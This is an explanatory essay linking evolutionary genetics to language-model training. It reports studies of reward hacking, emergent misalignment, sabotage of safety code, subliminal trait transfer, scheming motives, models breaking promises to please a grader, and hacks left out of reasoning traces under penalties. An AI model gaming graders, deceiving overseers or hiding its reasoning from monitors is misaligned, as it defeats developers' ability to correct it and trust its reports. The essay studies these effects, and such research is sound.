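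The method depends on measuring the right traits. A biologist who recorded only height would find a gradient of 0.2 and conclude that selection favoured tall plants. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* notes that links to unmeasured traits can even make a trait evolve in the opposite direction to the prediction. The regression also needs some plants that are tall but shallow-rooted or short but deep-rooted. Without them, no amount of data would show which trait mattered.

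### The farm foxes

A well-known correlated response comes from Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959. He chose the parents only for how calmly they behaved towards people, but within about ten generations some foxes also had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, as many domestic animals do. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in 1999 that about 12% of the tame foxes had a white patch on the head, compared with less than 1% of ordinary farm foxes. Floppy ears remained rare in both groups.

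In 2020, Kathryn Lord and colleagues traced the founding foxes to Canadian fur farms, where people had been breeding them since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes on those farms were already friendly, and some already had white patches. The experiment therefore started with farm-bred animals and did not create the patches. Selection for tameness could still have made the patches more common, but so could genetic drift in a small breeding population. Nobody measured the founders' G-matrix, so we can't use Lande's equation to tell which it was.

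### The same equation for a network

In training, an unscored trait changes according to the overlap between its gradient and the objective's. Adding the optimiser turns this into Lande's equation. Momentum aside, one step changes the weights by $M\nabla U$, where $U$ is performance and $M$ is the metric from Frank's law, which sets the step size for each weight. To first order, trait $z_i$ changes by

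$$\Delta z_i=\nabla z_i^{\top}M\,\nabla U.$$

If performance depends on the weights only through a list of traits, the chain rule gives $\nabla U=\sum_j\beta_j\nabla z_j$, where $\beta_j$ is the gain in performance per unit of trait $j$. Substituting this in gives

$$\Delta z_i=\sum_jG_{ij}\,\beta_j,\qquad G_{ij}=\nabla z_i^{\top}M\,\nabla z_j.$$

Each diagonal entry of the matrix measures how easily training can change one trait, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two traits depend on the same weights.

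The choice of optimiser can determine whether training raises or lowers an unscored trait. For example, a network might have two weights, with a performance gradient of (1, 0.1) and a trait gradient of (−1, 5). Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the performance gradient, so the trait changes in proportion to −1 + 0.5 and falls. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so the trait changes in proportion to −1 + 5 and rises.

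Stillwell's *Natural selection is empirical risk minimisation* also treats the breeder's equation as a rescaled gradient step. The analogy is limited because a population's G-matrix at any given moment does not depend on what selection favours, whereas Adam sets its step sizes from the objective's gradients. Two objectives can therefore produce different G-matrices from the same starting model.

### Building a G-matrix for a language model

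One proposal is to calculate this table for traits such as honesty, flattery and coding skill. It starts from the neural tangent kernel $K$, which links a network's outputs on different inputs. If $a_i$ lists how trait $i$ depends on the model's outputs, then

$$G_{ij}=a_i^{\top}K\,a_j.$$

A researcher could avoid computing the whole kernel by writing a score for each trait, calculating each score's gradient with respect to the weights, and taking the overlap of each pair of gradients, weighted by the optimiser. Thirty traits need 30 gradients and give 465 distinct entries. For a model with 7 billion weights, each gradient is a list of 7 billion numbers, but training already produces lists of that length at every step.

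The scores are harder to get right. Researchers usually measure traits by having another model judge free-form answers, and the judge's verdict has no gradient. For flattery, they can instead use the log probability of prepared flattering answers minus that of prepared frank ones, but the model might flatter in ways the prepared answers don't include.

The table would also go out of date. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, studied small updates to nine language models. The gradient typically predicted the effect of a single update on the loss well. But the main directions of the task gradients rotated within 16 to 80 steps, and the result of two updates could depend on their order. A step on task A changes the gradient of task B, and vice versa. For two steps of size $\eta$, the leading difference between the two orders is

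$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B),$$

where $g$ is a task's gradient and $H$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. This expression matched the measured differences almost exactly when both came from the same data. It failed to predict the effects of order on new data.

Some of the kernel's movement during training is systematic. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that in small networks trained with large steps, the kernel's leading directions turn towards the function the network is learning. A G-matrix calculated before training can therefore forecast the first few dozen steps, but longer forecasts require recalculating it during training.

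### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said that the code was for a security course.

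Training on other narrow datasets has similar effects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Reinforcement learning can also change traits linked to the rewarded one. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, it also behaved badly in other settings. In one evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment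 by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated just as much. *Shallow Beliefs* reproduced both the misalignment and the remedy in a simple open-source setting. It also reports an attempt to break the link by training the model on documents meant to instil a protective belief. The model seemed to adopt the belief, but learning to cheat still made it misaligned.

Lande's equation only describes these discoveries after the fact. Insecure coding and hostility can be described as having a high covariance, but nobody had measured it beforehand. The security-course result also shows that the predictions depend on how traits are defined. A table with one entry for "writes insecure code" would predict the same side effects in both versions of the experiment. Researchers learned only from the results that the table would need separate entries for writing such code on request and for inserting it unasked.

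One testable prediction of the equation is that if selection acts on a single trait, each unit of change in that trait should bring a fixed amount of change in a linked one, however strong the selection. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found something close to this. They trained five models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, as geneticists do with yes-or-no traits such as diseases, so that 50% became 0 and 84% became 1. On this scale, the rates in two fields followed nearly the same straight line across models. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. A line fitted to four of the models typically explained about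 two thirds of the variation in the fifth, and 94% for sycophancy.

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope for medical and do-it-yourself advice by restricting which layers, or successive stages of the network, they trained. It was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If unsafe medical advice rose from 50% to 84%, and unsafe do-it-yourself advice started at 16%, the first slope would raise the latter to about 36% and the second to about 26%. This fits the equation, since freezing a weight removes its contribution to every entry of the G-matrix. For sycophancy, however, the slope stayed near 1 whichever layers they trained.

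### Forecasts made before training

Developers can't use the line to predict misalignment in advance, because it requires the rate of unsafe medical advice after training. Nadaf tried to forecast changes using gradients. For 75 groups of questions, he calculated how much the first Adam step on insecure code would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. These estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured during training, up to 375 steps later.

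The correlation helps identify which questions have answers that training changes easily, but it is a poor guide to which datasets are dangerous. Harmless chat overlapped more with misalignment than insecure code did (0.0233 against 0.0192, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a developer who ranked datasets by this number would have rejected the harmless chat before the insecure code. Insecure code did overlap more than the same code with an educational framing, but only by about 7%, and the models' behaviour did not show the same difference. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational version.

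Activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text, also mainly help predict which questions are susceptible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' activations on many questions before any narrow training. From these they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how well aligned the models' answers were after training.

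There is better evidence that the links exist before fine-tuning. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Adding this direction, called a steering vector, to the activations as the model runs can make it express the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. When Nadaf blocked a small set of them throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment did not separate the side effect from the trained behaviour.

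Activation steering also has side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) predicts their direction and relative order from the original model, but not their size. Simple measures of the similarity between two traits were poor predictors.

### Subliminal learning

The linear equation works best on a stranger effect, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from the lists, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

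Their theory covers a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Suppose the teacher differs from that starting point by a small weight change $\Delta$, and let $J$ be the table of how the outputs depend on the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, its first gradient step is $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own change is

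$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,|J\Delta|^2\ge0.$$

A square is never negative, so training can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls through one small gradient step, training the student to imitate the teacher's number lists will either strengthen the student's preference for owls or leave it unchanged.

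This explains the side effect because it predicts it from the shared weights, without any link in meaning between owls and numbers. It also implies that transfer should be weaker between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small Pythia models. Between identical models, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, usually by a wide margin. When the models had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, and the typical increase among them was less than one percentage point. The theory allows some transfer between unrelated models, because it gives only a sufficient condition, but it doesn't explain that transfer.

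The theory describes one small training step by a student whose teacher was itself changed by training, but in most experiments the teacher only follows an instruction. Practical details also matter more than the theory suggests. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. With an adapter of rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with no standing instructions. Its rate before training was 8.9%. The effect faded at very low and very high ranks, and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights in Pythia.

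Researchers can partly predict which traits will transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extracted a steering vector for each of 16 animals and tested it on the untrained model. Students later usually learned to prefer the animals whose vectors had worked well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in their models, but it disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is easier to measure. Blank and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer the traits, while Tang and colleagues made it work with a much higher learning rate.

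Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, came closest to measuring a full table of correlated responses. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 different preferences and recorded how each student's probability of naming each of the 30 changed. Related traits moved together. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise the student's liking for green more than its liking for emerald. In 75.3% of cases, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

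Lande's equation allows a linked trait to move further than the selected one. If emerald has a variance of 0.25, green has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 0.5, selection for emerald alone moves green twice as far as emerald. A G-matrix must be symmetric and the measured table is not, but the table records responses to whole training runs, and some teachers' data may change the student more than others'. Zhao and Zhong could partly predict the table by adding each teacher's internal shift to the untrained student, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings.

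A one-step overlap also leaves out the running averages that the optimiser keeps from earlier steps. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) identifies these averages as a carrier of subliminal traits. A trait's trace can remain in them and affect the weights only during later steps.

### Side effects that do not add up

With a fixed G-matrix, a trait that has no overlap with the objective never changes. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show how this fails for safety training. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss and $\nabla g$ the rate at which it changes as the weights move. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by

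$$-t\,g+\tfrac12t^2\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term may have no component in any direction that matters for safety, while the second does. Movement in those directions then grows as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. If the model starts at the best point for safety, the damage grows as the square of the movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. This could explain why harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens a model's refusals quite suddenly. However, the proof covers only early training under stated conditions, and Springer and colleagues could not feasibly measure the curvature in real models. They tested a simpler overlap score on seven datasets. It mostly separated harmful from benign data when they trained all the weights, but not when they trained adapters. The score also requires the finished weight change, so it can't predict the damage before training.

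A fixed G-matrix also implies that pressures add, so if two datasets don't change a trait separately, training on both shouldn't change it either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a clear exception in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the combined training still had no effect.

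The explanation resembles the problem of the plants whose roots and stems always vary together. In the first dataset, every example includes both the number task and the name Michael, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. Training mostly credits the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the task is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression in which the student acquires a fraction

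$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

of the teacher's trait. Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to crediting the task and the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and a perfect match, the fraction is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

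The result shows that measuring each dataset's overlap at the start and adding the measurements doesn't work, because what an example teaches depends on the errors that remain after the other examples have had their effect. It doesn't rule out every linear explanation, since this regression is itself a linear model. The regression doesn't explain everything, however, as the German effect disappeared when plain gradient descent replaced Adam.

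Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with reward hacking. They trained a model on examples of cheating under an instruction that asked for it, and 6.7% of its answers under that instruction were misaligned. When they replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal instruction was only 4.5%. A developer who tested only the cheating examples would have judged them almost harmless. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data.

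## Why reward alone does not settle which motive a model acquires

### Equal fitness, zero bits

A model might repair faulty programs because it is trying to give the user working code, or because it is trying to do whatever it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will reward. The second motive is called reward-seeking. If the grader rewards only working repairs, both motives earn the same score, so they have the same fitness.

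We can treat motives as types in a population, with each motive's share being the probability that it drives the model's next attempt. Suppose that at first 90% of attempts come from confusion and fail, 8% come from a wish to help, and 2% come from reward-seeking. If selection removes every failure, the wish to help ends up with 80% and reward-seeking with 20%. The population has moved by $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. But the odds between the two successful motives are still 4 to 1, because selection changes the ratio of two shares only by the ratio of their fitnesses:

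$$\frac{q_i}{q_j}=\frac{p_i}{p_j}\cdot\frac{w_i}{w_j}.$$

All 3.3 bits concern whether the model succeeds. Selection has supplied zero bits about why it succeeds.

A small difference in reward changes this. Suppose reward-seeking starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 against the wish to help, but earns 0.6 per round against 0.5, perhaps because a tenth of the tests contain errors that only a model aiming at the test would satisfy. If fitness equals reward, each round multiplies the odds by 1.2. They become even after

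$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1.2}\approx 38\text{ rounds},$$

and reach 1,000 to 1 in favour of reward-seeking after 38 more. The starting odds amount to about 10 bits, and each round supplies 0.26.

That calculation assumes pure reweighting, which never loses a rare type. Ordinary policy gradients increase rare behaviours much more slowly, and a program that learns from samples may never increase them. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports tests of models on problems where a familiar action usually worked but switching to another was sometimes better. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the original training data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of samples learned to use it, but none of 90 runs did when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer. Reinforcement learning also cut the original model's small probability of choosing the better action by between a quarter and a half,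 because the familiar action kept earning reward. A motive at odds of 1 to 1,000 might therefore dwindle instead of taking over in 76 rounds.

### Starting odds that widen

Policy gradients also do not preserve the odds between equally fit motives. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* includes a proof that, in a simple softmax model with two equally rewarded options, the odds keep shifting toward the option that starts out more likely. The two options have equal advantages, but the ordinary gradient scales each option's update by its probability, so the more likely option gets the larger update.

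The effect can be large. If the motives in the example each have their own logit, the odds of the wish to help over reward-seeking start at 4 to 1, rise to about 10 to 1 when the model succeeds half the time, and reach about 88 to 1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. None of this preference comes from the grader. If reward-seeking had started with 8% and the wish to help with 2%, the same odds would have favored reward-seeking.

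Luck can have a similar effect. When Geodesic simulated training with a finite number of samples, runs that started evenly balanced between two equally good options often ended up strongly favouring one. Which option they favoured depended on the first few samples. The runs varied less with larger batches and smaller steps.

Favourable starting odds protect a model for much less time if the bad option earns more reward. In another simulation, honest attempts earned an average reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80% of the problems, while a hack always earned 1. A model that started with both options equally likely learned to hack. If hacking started rare enough, the model first learned to solve the problems honestly, but it switched to hacking with enough further training.

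In a final simulation, two motives performed identically in training but differently elsewhere. Runs with different starting mixtures of the motives had exactly the same success rate throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well outside it. Geodesic states that these toy models don't prove anything about large language models. They do show that a developer could watch a run's complete reward curve and learn nothing about which motive was becoming dominant.

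### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the behavioral selection model, a method for predicting an AI's motives from how much each one contributes to its own selection and how likely it was to begin with. The method describes an AI in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence what the model does. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the model's actions in many contexts, which could be measured as the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities with and without the pattern. A motive is a pattern that favours actions based on a prediction that they will lead to a particular result.

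The method uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the main example, a coding agent's actions determine how many tests pass and what rating the agent gets from a reward model, a network trained to score outputs. The reward is the sum of these two numbers. Reward strengthens the patterns that produced the actions, which gives those patterns influence in deployment. That influence can then lead to other outcomes, such as long-term power. To estimate a motive's fitness, one works out which actions it would lead the model to take, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions increase the motive's influence in deployment.

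A motive can be fit without aiming at reward if its target shares a cause with reward. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If passing tests is the only way to raise that number, training will strengthen this motive just as it strengthens reward-seeking. If the model can instead edit the file, and the edit doesn't affect the reward used in training, editing it won't strengthen the motive. The motive's fitness therefore depends on what the model can do.

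Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motive that could reach maximum fitness in this graph:

| Family | What the motive aims at | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Its own selection, or a close cause of it such as reward | Probably keeps doing whatever training would reward |
| Schemers | Something that being selected helps to bring about, such as a long-term goal | Tries to gain power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
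| Mixed drives (they call these "kludges") | Many separate things that together earn high reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Depends on the particular drives |

The motive that developers intend is usually not on this list. A model that cares only about correct code loses some reward whenever a test is wrong, while a model with any of the listed motives would still pass that test.

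Developers also select models after training, by testing them and deciding which to release. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then train the behaviour away. A schemer has reason to refuse, because it wants to reach deployment. Such tests select against reward-seekers, but they may favour schemers competent enough to pass.

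Several families of motives tie for maximum fitness, so the prediction depends heavily on the prior, meaning everything other than reward that makes some motives more likely than others. Pretraining contributes to the prior by shaping which behaviours a model tries during reinforcement learning. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since a single general motive could take fewer parameters to store than many separate drives. Speed may favour mixed drives, because a habit works without any reasoning about reward. Schemers must reason the most, since they also have to work out why reward serves their goal.

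Mallen and Shlegeris also mention a counting argument that schemers are more likely because a vast number of different long-term goals would each produce one. A commenter objected that such arguments are invalid unless they account for which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, because we can't infer the goals' starting shares by counting them unless each goal is about equally likely. Another commenter argued that speed should be treated as part of selection, since slow reasoning matters only if it lowers reward. The reply was that a network can do only a limited number of successive calculations before each token, which rules out some long chains of reasoning regardless of reward.

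Nobody has measured any of these priors. Researchers can use the model to explain why a motive would do well in training, but they can't yet use it to estimate how likely a finished AI is to have that motive.

In a later clarification, Mallen wrote that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. An AI that thinks about its own goals could revise them in ways that training never rewarded. He also expects something like cultural evolution once AIs can remember and communicate well over long periods. He noted that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection on our ancestors' behaviour.

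### Reward as a tool that shapes the network

A rival view, associated with the researcher Alex Turner, is that a model need not aim at reward. On this view, reward reinforces the computations that contributed to the rewarded action, along with nearby ones that share their weights. A robot rewarded for collecting rubbish might acquire a circuit that triggers a grabbing movement whenever it recognises rubbish, without any concept of reward. A motive that would have earned more reward is not reinforced if it was never active. If so, ranking all conceivable motives by fitness predicts little about which one a model acquires, because the outcome depends on which computations happened to be active at each stage of training.

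For example, an AI might try a crude hack early in training, be penalized a few times and stop trying anything similar, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have earned high reward. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this sort of path dependence plausible, and concede that if it is common, their model would not help much in predicting motives. None of the 90 runs learned the rare switch, even though the better action had higher fitness, which is evidence for the rival view.

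The main argument for general motives is that training can reinforce them more often. Training reinforces a habit suited to one kind of task only when that kind of task comes up, whereas a general motive can earn reward on every kind. If a model has no habit for a new environment but can guess what would score well, and acting on the guess earns reward, the update strengthens its tendency to act on such guesses. Language models learn general patterns for a similar reason, since a general pattern helps predict far more text than a memorised passage does. However, developers may use so few kinds of reward that one narrow drive for each is enough.

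### How many environments favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026), a post that proposes a toy model of this competition, asks how varied training must be before reward-seeking wins. It sorts every attempt at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s$ the average reward of such attempts and $\ell$ the average reward of the others, then overall performance in one environment is

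$$J=p\,s+(1-p)\,\ell.$$

The probability $p$ is the propensity for reward-seeking. The difference $s-\ell$ is the skill gap, which is positive if thinking about the grader helps. The post calls $\ell$ the local skill because it comes from habits that suit one environment and may be useless in another.

Training changes all three quantities at once. With $z$, $x$ and $y$ as the logits of $p$, $s$ and $\ell$, gradient ascent on $J$ gives a simple version of the dynamics:

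$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-\ell),\qquad \frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\alpha_\ell\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell).$$

The propensity rises when the skill gap is positive and falls when it is negative. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants $\alpha$, which the post calls learnabilities, set how quickly each quantity responds.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with a skill advantage, provided the local skill doesn't catch up too soon, or it can start level and improve fast enough to pull ahead. Otherwise, the local skill closes the gap while reward-seeking is still rare, and thinking about the grader no longer earns the model extra reward.

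Adding environments can change the result through transfer, meaning that learning in one environment affects others. Suppose reward-seeking starts at 0.1% and earns a reward of 0.6, local habits earn 0.4, and all the learnabilities are equal. With one environment, the simple equations predict that the local skill catches up before the propensity changes noticeably. Now suppose many environments share a single propensity but skills do not transfer. Every environment increases the shared propensity, while each local skill develops separately. Reward-seeking then wins if there are more than about 3,000 environments.

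*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. It rises as the starting propensity falls, roughly in a straight line on a log-log plot. The simple equations suggest that this happens because the push on a rare propensity is proportional to its size, so a propensity that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments, or 30,000 in the example. The post also reports simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skills, learnabilities and similarity to one another. Diversity again favoured reward-seeking, assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

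Those assumptions largely determine the result, and nobody has yet run the test the post proposes, which is to train language models to have a known skill gap and a known starting propensity, then check whether the predicted threshold appears. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* found that once training had reinforced switching, models also switched in cases where they had never tried the specific action. This is some related evidence that a general habit can spread, though the habit was not reward-seeking.

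Commenters on the post raised several objections:

- The model has no cost for acquiring or using a skill. If one general skill replaces thousands of local ones, reward-seeking might win from any starting propensity because it is cheaper. If it works only on top of good local skills, a network might never find it worth learning.
- Transfer across environments doesn't define reward-seeking. Arithmetic also transfers widely.
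- The model separates thinking about the grader from merely acting in ways that score well, but leaves out whether the AI plans ahead. An AI could plan carefully to exploit a flawed measure of success without ever treating the grading process as something it could change.
- The post describes reward-seeking as a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training to protect goals its developers don't share. One commenter suggested that an AI with a slightly wrong goal might look deceptively aligned simply by pursuing that goal, without thinking about reward. Another replied that this would be ordinary misgeneralisation, which might go unnoticed but would not involve the AI actively resisting detection.

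The post states that it treats the two kinds of skill as unrelated, which is probably unrealistic. Someone who learns to program well can use that ability whether or not they are thinking about the grader. If local skills also improved reward-seeking attempts, but reward-seeking skills did not improve local ones, reward-seeking would win more easily.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

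Training can't separate two motives that earn the same reward, but an experiment can put the model in a situation where they lead to different actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this by changing what models believed (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one coding style and another authority preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each authority liked but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

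The opposing authority was necessary because a model that wanted to please users might otherwise assume that users shared the grader's taste, and adopt the grader's style for that reason. The researchers saw such inferences in early trials. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority, then the grader gap is

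$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The subscripts show which style each authority prefers, and $\neg f$ is the opposite of $f$. The gap is zero if the model ignores both authorities, positive if it follows the grader, and negative if it follows the other authority. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues used log odds instead of plain rates, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit.

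They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear in short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises, but mixed in two other evaluations that the researchers examined closely.

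They also tested honesty. In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't complete its task otherwise. The documents now set a grader that rewards finishing the task against a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse:

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
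|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model chose whether to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

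To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement mostly identified the right authority, but in three of four evaluations the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

A separate check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning until they cheated by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for one coding style was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so Redwood's training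 seems to have made the models more sensitive to the grader in general, as well as teaching them to edit tests. This fits the evidence from emergent misalignment that training on a narrow task can change a model broadly.

The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task. A large gap doesn't completely identify a motive either, because a model that values approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants approval to reach deployment would both follow the grader. In the terms of the behavioral selection model, the experiment can distinguish both from a model that does what its developers intend, but not from each other.

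### Rewarding a model for what it says about its motives

A more direct approach would be to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The o3 checkpoints' reasoning sometimes explicitly described satisfying a grader as the goal. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, their reasoning discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted it in 39% to 42%. Reading the reasoning would therefore miss some cases even if nobody had trained the model to hide them.

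Penalising what the model writes can make this worse. The material that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon, which includes *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

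A hack that the model discusses can earn the same reward as one it doesn't mention, so without a penalty for discussing hacks, the two are equally fit. The penalty lowers the fitness of only the discussed hack. Over the run, the odds that a hack was silent rose about 4.5-fold. If the 26% increase applies to the hacks, silent hacks became about four times as common, while discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. Someone who judged the run by how often the model mentioned hacking would have concluded that the penalty was working.

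## Evolution or selective breeding as the comparison for training

The best-known argument that a model may have goals other than what its developers reward is an analogy with human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make it in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter is meant to counter the intuition that developers who keep selecting for friendly AIs will end up with friendly AIs. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet those descendants use contraception and sweeten drinks with sucralose, which supplies almost no energy.

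### What the argument claims

For most of human history, a taste for sweetness led people to calories about as reliably as a desire for calories would have. The two motives had nearly equal fitness, so selection did almost nothing to determine which one people would have. The motives began to favor different foods only when chemists learned to make sweeteners without calories.

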